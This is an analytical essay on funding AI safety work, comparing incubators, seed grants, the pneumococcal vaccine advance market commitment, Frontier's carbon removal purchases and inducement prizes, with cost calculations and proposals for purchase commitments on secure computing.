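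In about 2023, AIM estimated that two in five of its charities matched or exceeded the best in their fields. Another two in five were running steadily with less impressive results, and the rest had closed or might close. Charity Entrepreneurship says it has paid out $3.6 million in seed grants and its charities have reached more than 75 million people. The seed grants come to about 2% of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. But these are AIM's own estimates, and "reached" can cover anything from a vaccination reminder to a radio advertisement.

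Closing an organisation can be a good result. The Maternal Health Initiative, an AIM charity, trained health workers in Ghana to give family planning advice. Its founders shut it down in 2024 because they had concluded that other charities could use the money better. They could compare its cost-effectiveness with that of other health programmes. AI safety founders can rarely make such a comparison, so a weak group may carry on for years because nobody has evidence that it should close.

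Nigeria's YouWiN! competition provides a randomised test. It attracted almost 24,000 applicants in its first round and gave about 1,200 winners an average of nearly $50,000, in instalments that depended on meeting basic milestones. The organisers chose the highest scorers directly and drew 720 other winners by lottery from the remaining strong candidates. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), the economist David McKenzie compared the lottery's winners and losers.

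Three years later, about 91% of the winners who had applied to start a new firm were running one, compared with 54% of the losers. Winning also raised the chance of having at least ten workers by more than 20 percentage points. Both groups had attended a four-day business planning course, so the course doesn't explain the difference. McKenzie found that the winners mostly used the grants to buy equipment and hire people.

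McKenzie and Dario Sansone later found that, among these candidates, the judges' scores did not predict which firms survived or how much they grew, and machine learning did little better. An incubator that spends weeks ranking its last 30 applicants may be wasting much of that time.

Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator, gave founders about $40,000 and shared office space without taking equity. A smaller group also received schooling, including regular meetings with staff, peers and outside experts to set goals and review progress. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee compared teams just above and below the cut-offs for each kind of support. Their 2018 study, *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, found no evidence that cash and office space helped on their own. Teams that also had the schooling raised more money and grew more.

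The Nigerian and Chilean results may differ because the founders had different access to other funding. A Nigerian entrepreneur who lost the lottery had few other ways to borrow or raise $50,000. Start-Up Chile attracted technology founders from around the world, many of whom could look for investors elsewhere. Well-connected AI safety founders are probably more like the Start-Up Chile founders, and need good advice more than another small grant. The money may matter much more to founders whom no safety funder knows.

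### Cost per surviving organisation

Let F be the fixed cost of running a programme, n the number of teams, g the seed money for each team and s the share of teams still operating after three years. Then

cost per surviving organisation = (F + ng) / ns

Suppose a programme costs $600,000 to run, a little less than Catalyze first planned to spend, and gives each of ten teams $200,000. The total is $2.6 million. If five teams survive, each survivor costs $520,000. But some of the five might have survived anyway, and a donor cares about the ones that would not have. The survival rates below are illustrative, since no AI safety incubator is old enough to have a reliable figure.

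| Teams that survive, out of ten | Teams that would have survived anyway | Cost per survivor | Cost per extra organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | $325,000 | $650,000 |
| 5 | 2 | $520,000 | $867,000 |
| 3 | 1 | $867,000 | $1.3 million |

Even $1.3 million may be less than the cost of one staff-year at Resolution. Survival is a low standard, though. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, expects most early grants in this field to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest. If only one team in twenty becomes important, each important organisation costs $5.2 million, which is still low compared with the grants that established groups now receive.

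Incubation itself can't use much money. At $260,000 per team, a donor would have to fund about 385 teams to spend $100 million a year. With two founders each, that would be 770 people, more than half the number who now work in AI safety. A more realistic 40 teams would cost $10.4 million.

Their later budgets could be much larger. If 20 of the 40 survive, 18 of them might settle at $2 million a year and two might grow to $20 million, slightly less than Epoch's new yearly grant. Together they would spend $76 million a year, about seven times the cost of incubating the whole group. Some would grow by hiring from existing safety organisations, so the field as a whole would gain less.

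Timaeus shows what a small amount of initial funding can lead to. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, it began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors and is now part of Resolution. Manifund picked this example because it turned out so well.

This calculation doesn't apply to Tailwind's biggest grants. A new organisation that receives $100 million straight away needs close investigation, so donors who want to spend hundreds of millions through Tailwind will still need experienced grantmakers.

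### Companies and drift from the mission

Chen prefers companies for many projects because customers give them feedback. A research nonprofit can satisfy its donors for years without producing anything useful, whereas a software company finds out quickly if nobody will pay. He also expects nonprofits with bigger budgets to need tools and services that companies can sell them. Surplus is looking for software that helps people reason and cooperate, websites that explain AI to the public, and systems for the field itself, such as a better way to process grants.

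Sales only show whether customers are satisfied, and the biggest customers for AI safety products are often the companies that build the AI. Coefficient warns founders that a company's revenue may not track the impact they care about. A firm might begin by testing models for dangerous behaviour, then find that developers pay more for help making models better at coding.

Alumni of GovAI's programmes founded Trajectory Labs, which makes safety evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments for frontier developers. A model practises tasks in these environments and learns from its successes and failures. The environments can teach safer behaviour, but the same skills and equipment can also make models more capable, so a charitable donor who supports such a company needs to know which environments it sells.

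Seldon admits that some of its companies may drift away from problems that matter for safety. It has helped several of them become public-benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Coefficient funds companies only if they take this form. The form offers limited protection, because normally only shareholders can sue directors who neglect the public purpose, and those shareholders may want higher profits.

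Catalyze's original plan included help choosing investors and writing a stricter charter. A donor could also write conditions into the funding agreement, such as a right to veto the sale of certain products. Strict conditions put off ordinary investors, so such terms are easiest to get when the donor is the company's main source of money. Early donors who receive shares may also make money, though at Seldon any return goes to the donor's Manifund balance.

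Nonprofits can also drift towards whatever their biggest donor likes. They are still the better choice for work that nobody will buy, such as investigating accidents at AI companies or warning the public about them.

### Mentors and follow-on funding

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Chen that he has advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator. His usual reason is that they have never done valuable work in the field where they want to advise others. He is tentatively excited about Surplus, partly because Chen has built software for this community.

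Habryka's objection is more about the quality of mentors than their number. Giving 40 teams two hours of advice a week for 12 weeks takes 960 hours, which is about half of one person's working year, or 24 hours each from 40 mentors. But a team working on chip security needs someone who knows chips, and the few people who have built a successful safety organisation are usually still running it. Donors have a reason to pay for such mentors' time, because founders in the Chilean study benefited from the programme only when it included regular advice.

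Graduates also need money after the programme ends. Catalyze rated a lack of later funding as one of the more likely reasons its organisations would fail, and set up a network of donors to reduce that risk. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes rounds of three to six proposals, with about $50,000–300,000 of support for each. Six teams receiving $300,000 each would get $1.8 million in total, too little for the eleven organisations in the first group to hire the people they wanted.

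Tailwind could fill much of this gap, since its middle range starts at $2 million. It would help more if Coefficient and each incubator agreed in advance what a graduate must achieve to qualify, as YouWiN! did with its instalments, because founders could then hire with more confidence. An incubator should also have some of this money in cash before it accepts a group, in case AI shares fall.

### Founders who would have started anyway

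Programmes prefer people with skill, drive and contacts, who are also the most likely to succeed without one. When a commenter asked what difference Seldon had made, its co-founder Esben Kran claimed responsibility for at least $565,000 of investment that the companies would not otherwise have received, which is under 6% of the $10 million they raised. He also said that Seldon had kept out a predatory investor and made one company's funding round possible, which are harder to quantify.

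Catalyze's participants estimated that the programme had saved them about 11 months on average. If so, many of them would eventually have started an organisation anyway, and the programme mainly added 11 months of work by each group. Ronak Mehta, one of Coordinal's founders, however, said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. Even if the programme had cost the full $635,000 originally planned, that would be about $58,000 for each of the eleven organisations, or roughly $5,000 per month saved. That would be good value even if the participants had overestimated the time saved several times over.

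Leaving a frontier developer is a bigger step, and many employees might never do it without a grant. Tailwind may therefore change more careers per founder than a programme for people who have already resigned. Any safety work that the founders leave behind would reduce this benefit.

Incubators could measure their effect by copying the Nigerian lottery. They would accept the clearly outstanding teams, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. About 20 teams in each group would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Nigeria, but detecting an effect of 20 percentage points would require nearly 100 per group. No AI safety programme is large enough to run the bigger test alone, so several would have to pool their applicants. They would also have to track the teams that lost the draw as carefully as those that won.

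## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines

Incubators, like ordinary grants, pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product, or top up its price, if it meets a stated specification. The best-known example paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it in 2007.

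Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that by early 2020 three vaccines had reached the market and more than 150 million children had received one. They estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. All three economists belonged to the expert group that helped design the scheme, so they know it well but also have a stake in its reputation.

### Why firms build too little

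When the donors made their pledge, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed over 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries couldn't afford it, and it targeted the strains common in rich countries.

Besides poverty, there was what economists call a hold-up problem. A vaccine maker has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Once the factory exists, the firm is better off accepting any price above the cost of making another dose, and buyers know this. A firm that expects buyers to force the price down will build a smaller factory, or none.

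Suppose a factory costs $300 million and makes 30 million doses of a vaccine a year for ten years. Each dose costs $2 to make and is worth $3.50 to the buyer. Over ten years the doses are worth $450 million more than they cost to make, so the factory is worth building. But if the buyer and the firm split the difference when they bargain, the price will be $2.75 a dose. The firm then earns $225 million above its production costs, which is $75 million less than the factory cost.

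More generally, let v be the value of a dose to the buyer, c the cost of making it, Q the number of doses, F the cost of the factory, and β the share of the gain that the firm can win in bargaining. The factory is worth building if

(v − c)Q > F

but the firm will build it only if

β(v − c)Q > F

A binding promise made before construction can close this gap, because the firm no longer has to rely on its bargaining power afterwards.

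### The contract, step by step

Gavi, a partnership of governments, UN agencies and foundations that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, ran the scheme. Little of the money was philanthropic. According to Gavi, Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each.

Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) contains the terms, which worked as follows:

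1. The donors signed grant agreements with the World Bank, which in turn promised to pay out up to $1.5 billion.
2. WHO drew up a product specification. Among other things, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of invasive disease in the target region, need no more than three doses in a child's first year, and keep for two years in a refrigerator.
3. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine qualified. Nobody could appeal against its decisions.
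4. Each firm promised to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose apart from adjustments for inflation and certain rises in cost. It could take up to five years to build the capacity.
5. In return, the firm received a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a top-up that raised the price of its early doses to $7.

Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised X million of them earned

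share of the fund = (X / 200) × $1.5 billion

The British company GSK and the American company Pfizer each agreed in March 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each earned $225 million. At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, that covers about 64 million doses, or a little over two years' supply. Each firm must then offer the other 236 million doses at the capped price.

If Gavi buys all 300 million doses at the starting price of $3.50, the firm receives $1.05 billion plus the $225 million top-up, an average of $4.25 a dose. The top-up adds only 75 cents a dose over the whole contract, but the firm gets it early, when it has a factory to pay for.

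Linking the money to promised capacity gives a supplier more reason to expand. If the donors had simply paid an extra $3.50 per dose until the fund ran out, the money would have covered about 429 million doses. A single supplier making 30 million doses a year would have collected the full $1.5 billion in about 14 years. Doubling its capacity would have brought in the same amount in about seven years. Under the actual formula, doubling capacity from 30 million to 60 million doses a year raises the firm's share from $225 million to $450 million.

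Early payment also gives a firm a reason to leave once it has collected its share. Under the standard contract, a firm that broke its promise had to return the subsidy in proportion to the doses it had not delivered. If it stopped after 100 million of its 300 million doses, it would owe $150 million. For a set period, it would also owe any extra cost of buying replacement doses. If Gavi couldn't find enough replacements, the firm would have to return the whole subsidy.

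UNICEF, which places the orders for Gavi, promised much less. It had to buy only 20% of one year's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For a 30-million-dose contract, that is 13.5 million doses, worth $94.5 million at $7 each, or about 7% of what the firm could hope to earn. UNICEF could choose how much to order beyond that. The AMC therefore mainly guaranteed the price, and firms still carried most of the risk that countries wouldn't want the vaccine.

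In 2013 Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the doses it had contracted to buy from Pfizer between 2013 and 2015. In return, Pfizer cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40, and then to $3.30 from 2014, including on the remaining doses in its earlier contracts.

### Supply, prices and children reached

The contracts came in five rounds. The figures below come from Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, a page that also covers the later rounds.

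| Signed | Firms | Doses promised a year | Share of the fund | Long-run price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 60 million | $450 million | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 36 million | $270 million | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK and Pfizer | 50 million | $375 million | $3.40, with Pfizer at $3.30 from 2014 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
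| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The firms promised a total of 175 million doses a year in return for $1.31 billion. The remaining $187.5 million was not allocated to vaccine makers in these five rounds.

Supply under the contracts grew from 5.5 million doses in 2010 to 176 million in 2017, enough for nearly 60 million children at three doses each. GSK cut its price to $3.05 in 2017, and Pfizer was charging $2.90 by 2019. At about that time, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose, and the US government $137.

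The AMC had less influence over when countries adopted the vaccine. India, by far the largest country eligible for Gavi's support, didn't start using it until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if India had adopted it as widely as another vaccine it introduced in 2013, another 79 million children could have received it by 2018, on top of the 143 million who did. They suggest that Gavi should have considered waiving the 20 cents a dose that countries contributed, since even a small increase in uptake would have justified the cost.

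Coverage has continued to rise. According to Gavi, the share of children who had received all three doses in the 57 countries it now supports rose from 56% in 2019 to 75% in 2024, mostly because India completed its rollout. Worldwide coverage passed 70% in 2025, according to Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*. Pneumococcus still kills an estimated 211,000 children under five a year, far fewer than the estimated 700,000 in the mid-2000s. However, the two estimates come from different sources, and better nutrition and treatment may explain part of the fall.

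Estimates of the lives saved also differ. A WHO consultation, reported by Andrejko, Hosangadi and colleagues, estimated that 190,000 pneumococcal deaths were averted worldwide between 2000 and 2015. The figure of 700,000 in Kremer and colleagues' paper covers the years after 2015, when supply was much larger. It may also include deaths that vaccinated children would have suffered later, as Gavi's totals do.

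Both figures measure what the vaccines achieved, not how much of it was due to the AMC. But Pinsent (2024), in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, credits the AMC with speeding up development and distribution by about five years and so saving 700,000 lives.

### The comparison with rotavirus

Kremer and colleagues tried to estimate the AMC's effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with another new vaccine that Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. They considered six programmes and chose the one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. They rejected the other five because three used older vaccines, few rich countries used the yellow fever vaccine widely, and the HPV vaccine goes to older children, who are harder to reach.

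The ratio of a vaccine's coverage in Gavi countries to its coverage worldwide reaches one when the poorer countries catch up with the world average. The pneumococcal vaccine reached that point almost five years sooner after its introduction than the rotavirus vaccine did. Shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were also worse.

They then calculated how many fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread at the slower pace. Let P<sub>t</sub> and R<sub>t</sub> be the pneumococcal and rotavirus ratios t years after introduction, W<sub>t</sub> the worldwide coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine, and N<sub>t</sub> the number of infants in Gavi countries. Then

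extra children immunised = Σ (P<sub>t</sub> − R<sub>t</sub>) × W<sub>t</sub> × N<sub>t</sub>

For example, if the ratios were 0.9 and 0.5 in a year with 40% worldwide coverage and 80 million infants, the difference would be 12.8 million children. Using the real figures, the differences for the second to tenth years add up to 67 million children. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, that is over 12 million years of healthy life.

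This is useful evidence that the rollout was fast, but one comparison can't show why. Companies may have found rotavirus vaccine harder to make in bulk, or health ministries may have cared more about pneumonia. The ratio also rises when richer countries are slow to adopt a vaccine, even if nothing changes in poorer ones.

The pneumococcal vaccine had help besides the AMC. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found much faster uptake than for earlier vaccines, but mentions separate programmes to speed up introduction and a strong WHO recommendation that came before the AMC. It concludes that the results can't be attributed to the AMC alone. The summary of *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed reviews of Kremer and colleagues' paper, says their estimates still need robustness checks.

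The AMC could have been worthwhile even if it caused only a small part of the speed-up. By 2018 Gavi had allocated about $1.24 billion to GSK and Pfizer, or about $100 for each of the 12 million healthy years. The ordinary price and delivery of the extra doses would add perhaps $75. If the AMC caused only a tenth of the speed-up, the cost rises to about $1,100 per healthy year. This is still below $1,638, the average annual income per person in Gavi countries in 2009, which was WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective health programme. However, a donor who could save a healthy year elsewhere for $150 would have done better to spend the money there.

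### Capacity rather than invention

There is little sign that the AMC sped up research, which Gavi had hoped it would do as well as speeding up supply. The scheme's second evaluation, published by Gavi, found no evidence that the AMC accelerated the vaccines already in development. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that pneumococcal disease was the wrong choice, because a vaccine already existed and the real obstacle was its price.

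That criticism is right about invention but underrates the value of manufacturing capacity. A finished vaccine saves nobody in Malawi if the factory makes only enough for Europe. The second evaluation found that the AMC helped expand supply by making firms more confident of demand and by encouraging them to put several doses in one vial, which also made the vaccine cheaper.

### The disputed price

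MSF also thinks the donors paid too much. It says the designers lacked information about the firms' costs and had too few experts on the vaccine industry, so they set the price cap higher than necessary. GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund and cut their prices by only about 15% in ten years.

Kremer and colleagues reply that a buyer needs to know the lowest price a firm will accept, which may be well above its production cost. The firm has to recover the cost of its factory, and it may fear that a very low price for poor countries will lead richer ones to demand a discount. Donors who offer too much waste some money, but offering too little is much worse because the firm may refuse and children go without the vaccine.

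They illustrate this by comparing $3.50 with $2.00. The lower price saves $1.50 on each dose, which the donors can spend on other health programmes. Let h be the healthy years that a dollar buys in those programmes, and f the chance that firms refuse the lower price. At $2.00, each dose costs donors $3.55 after adding the top-up and delivery and subtracting the country's contribution. The lower price is better if

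f < 1.50h / (0.063 − 3.55h)

If other programmes save a healthy year for $1,638, any chance above 1.5% that the lower price would be refused would justify paying $3.50. (The paper's main text gives 4% for this case, but its formula and table give 1.5%.) If they save one for $150, the chance of refusal would have to be above 25% to justify paying $3.50.

The calculation treats a refusal as final. Donors could have started at $2.50 and raised the offer if nobody accepted, though this would have caused some delay. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one firm would probably have taken less, since both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90. A price 50 cents lower would have saved $300 million on the 600 million doses in the first two contracts. MSF's recommendation that future buyers insist on seeing cost information is therefore sensible, even if that information is only a starting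 point for the negotiation.

### Shortages and the late third supplier

Demand exceeded forecasts in the early years. According to MSF, the firms expanded only enough to meet their contracts, which Gavi had based on those forecasts. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortage delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

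UNICEF had also chosen not to contract for all the doses that Gavi expected to need. After the first round, 70% of the fund remained unallocated. UNICEF kept some of the fund back in later rounds too, hoping to attract new manufacturers and get lower prices.

The new manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, took ten years to arrive. It signed its contract in June 2020 and received a 5% share of the fund. One of its executives had predicted that most of the money would go to big drug companies, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us". The Institute's long-run price of $2.00 a dose was 31% below the previous lowest. The terms set the early price at $7 for every firm, so a firm with a lower long-run price got a bigger top-up on each early dose. The Institute's top-up was $5, so it would collect its $75 million share on its first 15 million doses.

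It is hard to know whether the reserved money led the Serum Institute to enter the market. Its vaccine had also received substantial push funding, and the company could expect a large market in India. If it would have entered anyway, holding money back deprived children of vaccines and gained little. Faster contracts with the first two firms and a separate grant to help a third might have worked better.

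### Near-finished products and distant ones

The original idea was more ambitious. In 2004 Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs for diseases such as malaria, for which no good vaccine existed. A working group at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, then suggested trying AMCs both for diseases like these and for vaccines that were almost ready. The donors began with the second kind, choosing pneumococcal vaccines.

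*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) confirms with a formal model that nearly finished and distant products need different contracts. For a nearly finished product, the donor can read the trial results and mainly needs to pay for capacity, but doesn't know the firm's costs. For a distant product, the donor doesn't know which approach will work, and researchers know more about their own chances than they will admit in a grant application. With an AMC, the donor doesn't have to choose between them, but the reward must be large enough to cover the likely failures.

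Suppose a research programme costs $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a vaccine. To break even on average, a firm needs a profit of $2.5 billion if it succeeds. If it expects to split the fund equally with a later rival, the fund has to provide $5 billion in profit. Sharing the money among several suppliers was reasonable for pneumococcal vaccines, which firms had mostly developed already, but it could stop firms from starting work on a vaccine that is still far off.

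Donors can protect themselves by making users pay a little for the product. If a new malaria vaccine met every technical requirement but countries didn't want it, or if scientists had meanwhile wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease, nobody would pay even 20 cents and the donors would keep their money. Testing demand this way matters less when everyone can already see what the product does.

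Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might do more good overall, but they expect politics to favour near ones. Firms with a product almost ready have more reason to lobby, and a politician gets no credit for a vaccine that arrives 15 years later. Private donors have less need for quick success, so they could be better suited to distant targets.

### What a workable commitment needs

An advance market commitment needs a product that can be tested. The pneumococcal specification covered strains, doses, safety and storage, all of which laboratories and clinical trials could check. A firm could therefore work out in advance whether its vaccine was likely to qualify. Writing such a specification is political, since each firm will lobby for requirements that suit its own product.

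Firms also need a judge who doesn't gain from refusing to pay. The committee could relax the specification if no firm could meet it in time, but it couldn't tighten it. This protected firms from donors changing the rules after the factories had been built. The committee also ruled on requests for price increases, so neither Gavi nor the firms could set the long-run price alone.

The money must be just as hard to withdraw. Donors had signed legal agreements, and the World Bank was obliged to pay under a contract governed by English law, with disputes going to arbitration. A firm would have much less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars if the pledge could be revoked or was backed only by a single company's shares. The same applies to later uses of the model, in carbon removal and perhaps AI safety.

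The last requirement is that firms can predict demand. Gavi published forecasts, already had a system for buying and delivering vaccines, and accepted only countries where at least 70% of children were getting an older routine vaccine. Even so, its early forecasts were too low.

Demand for Covid-19 vaccines was much harder to predict. In 2021 Gavi agreed to buy doses from the American firm Novavax and paid $700 million in advance. Novavax ended the contract in late 2022, saying Gavi had failed to buy the 350 million doses it had promised, and later agreed to pay up to $475 million to settle the dispute, according to BioPharma Dive. Under the terms of the pneumococcal commitment, Gavi would have had to buy only a fraction of one year's supply, and Novavax would have carried most of the risk.

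## Purchase commitments and prizes: carbon removal and proposals for AI safety

Donors promised to buy pneumococcal vaccines that manufacturers had nearly finished developing. Frontier, owned by the payments company Stripe, has tried an AMC for a product that barely existed. It buys permanent carbon removal, in which carbon dioxide is taken out of the air and stored for more than 1,000 years.

Frontier launched in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. It planned to spend the money by 2030. Before Frontier launched, buyers worldwide had spent only about $30 million on carbon removal, as Pinsent notes. In June 2026 a group of companies that included Google and Anthropic promised another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. New contracts can run until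 2040.

### How Frontier buys

Frontier's *Apply* describes two kinds of purchase. In a prepurchase, buyers pay a young company about $250,000–1.5 million before it has removed any carbon. This is push funding, though the company also agrees to deliver some tonnes later. In an offtake agreement, usually worth $10–50 million, buyers promise a more mature company a fixed price for each tonne it delivers. Most of the money goes into offtakes.

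Vaulted Deep, which pumps organic waste into deep wells, has sold both. Frontier's buyers prepaid for 1,666 tonnes in 2023, and Vaulted delivered them all. The buyers then agreed to pay $58.3 million for another 152,480 tonnes by 2027, or about $382 a tonne, according to Bioenergy Insight's *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. Vaulted's chief executive said in Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* that the small first deal helped the company raise $8 million, partly because Frontier had checked its technology closely. Vaulted delivered 12,000 tonnes in 2024 instead of the 18,000 it expected, but Frontier's *annual update 2024* describes this as the most of any carbon removal company.

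The contracts are lenient about such shortfalls. Buyers pay only for certified tonnes from the project they agreed to support, and they can end the contract if a supplier misses a minimum quantity. But the supplier owes no damages. Buyers lose very little when tonnes arrive late or not at all (Bebbington 2024, *Publishing Frontier’s offtake agreement template*), whereas a health ministry waiting for vaccines could lose a lot.

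### What Frontier has bought so far

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes, an average of $370 a tonne, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%. At the average price, those tonnes are worth about $34 million, or 2% of what the members have promised.

Deliveries are growing quickly from a tiny base. Latitude Media counted 1,716 tonnes in 2024, two years after the launch. Suppliers delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025 and 63,800 between November 2025 and October 2026. In 2025 they began building facilities that should eventually remove 1.4 million tonnes a year. However, Frontier acknowledged in its *annual update 2025* (2026) that many companies delivered late or fell short that year, because equipment failed, storage sites weren't ready or certification took too long.

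Frontier wants suppliers to reach $100 a tonne eventually. The table compares prices in Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* with the long-run estimates in its *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

| Method | Tonnes contracted | Average offtake price | Current price range | Estimated price at very large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing carbon from plants and organic waste | 1.1 million | $332 | $214–690 | $60–200 |
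| Spreading crushed rock on farmland | 333,000 | $362 | $270–500 | $75–200 |
| Filtering carbon dioxide from the air | 141,000 | $715 | $394–1,818 | $200–300 |

The last column is a forecast by an organisation that needs prices to fall. Even on that forecast, air filtering would miss the $100 target.

### Differences from the vaccine commitment

Unlike Gavi, which offered every qualifying firm the same early price, Frontier chooses its suppliers and negotiates each price, so a company that meets all of Frontier's criteria may still get nothing. Frontier's staff have examined more than 500 companies with help from over 60 outside experts. Their experience gives little support to the hope, held by some people in AI safety, that purchase commitments will let donors spend billions with very little grantmaker time. Frontier's contracts are large, however, with seven offtake agreements accounting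 for $254 million in 2025.

Companies that pay for carbon removal also get no more of the climate benefit than anyone else. They buy it to meet a climate pledge or improve their reputation, and can stop when their priorities change. Poor countries, by contrast, wanted the vaccines and paid part of the price.

Microsoft made about 90% of carbon removal purchases in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. S&P Global puts its total at 36.4 million tonnes, about 20 times Frontier's. In April 2026 Microsoft employees told at least three developers that they were shelving contracts still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). An industry representative interviewed for Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) was calmer, because Microsoft's signed contracts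 would support projects for years. She thought the shortage of large projects was a bigger problem than demand. The signed contracts don't help developers who had counted on deals that were still unsigned.

Frontier now favours projects in places where government policy is likely to pay for carbon removal by the time Frontier's contracts end. It expects to make only 10–15 large commitments with the new money.

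The carbon removal industry has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds now, but it is unclear how much of that growth Frontier caused. By the end of 2024, Frontier's buyers had made prepurchases from 33 companies and were the first customers of 26 of them, so Frontier probably helped many of those companies start sooner. But Microsoft bought far more carbon removal, and governments were introducing subsidies at the same time.

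### Prizes that worked and one that expired

An inducement prize pays a fixed sum to whoever first reaches a stated goal. Unlike an AMC, it pays once and doesn't commit anyone to buying the product afterwards.

In 1996 the XPRIZE Foundation offered a $10 million prize, later called the Ansari XPRIZE, to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries took part. SpaceShipOne won in 2004, and Richard Branson licensed its technology for his space tourism company, Virgin Galactic.

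In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. No vehicle finished, so DARPA doubled the prize for the next year, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course and Stanford University's vehicle won. The contest brought talented people together to work on a problem where they could test their solutions in a day, and leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later worked on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

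The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures. The deadline passed in 2018 without a winner, after teams had raised or spent more than $420 million. One finalist, SpaceIL, reached the moon the following year but crashed. Donors pay little when nobody wins a prize, but teams and their funders can still spend a great deal trying to win it.

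### Whether a prize multiplies money

The Ansari teams spent more than $100 million in pursuit of $10 million, and supporters of prizes often describe this as a tenfold return. But the $100 million paid for engineers, fuel and workshops that could have produced something else. Let V be the value of everything the teams achieved because of the prize, and C the value of the extra resources they used. Then

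net benefit = V − C

The prize money doesn't affect the world's net gain because it only moves from the donor to the winner. If the teams use $100 million of resources to achieve something worth $150 million, the world gains $50 million. If they use $200 million to achieve the same thing, the world loses $50 million, even though the supposed leverage doubles to 20.

Prize money probably didn't cause all of this spending either. If the Ansari teams had equal chances of winning, each team's expected winnings were $385,000, about a tenth of what the average team spent. The teams must also have wanted future customers, publicity or the satisfaction of building a spacecraft, and some might have built one without the prize.

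XPRIZE's later $100 million contest for carbon removal has a similar problem. Supporters count the $3.3 billion that participating companies raised during the contest as a 33-fold return, but Frontier and Microsoft were also buying carbon removal throughout those years. Frontier's buyers made a prepurchase in 2023 from Mati Carbon, which later won the contest. Crediting all of the investment in Mati to both the prize and Frontier would count the same money twice.

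Duplicated effort can be worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will work. If each team independently has a 10% chance of success, 10 teams have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 20 teams have an 88% chance. The second 10 teams cost as much as the first 10 but add only 23 percentage points.

Whether a prize makes sense for AI safety depends mainly on who competes. If investors back a team with money they would otherwise have put into a video game, little is lost that a safety donor cares about. But if 20 teams of five experienced safety researchers spent a year competing for a $10 million prize, they would use up $50 million of work, at $500,000 per person. Those 100 researchers are 7% of the field's workforce, and 19 of the teams might have nothing to show for it.

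### Proposals for AI safety

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes matching the form of funding to the maturity of the technology. The US government would make fast grants for basic research and use AMCs where it could define clear technical milestones. The memo's example is a secure computing cluster for training large AI models. Protecting such a cluster against foreign governments may take years of research, and companies may not start without a clear sign that someone will buy the result.

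Secure computing is a good candidate for a purchase commitment because a donor can hire skilled attackers to test it, but much of the underlying technology is at an early stage. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2–10 million in ordinary grants for designs and prototypes, such as chips that can prove where they are. Donors probably need to fund research on products like these before they promise to buy them.

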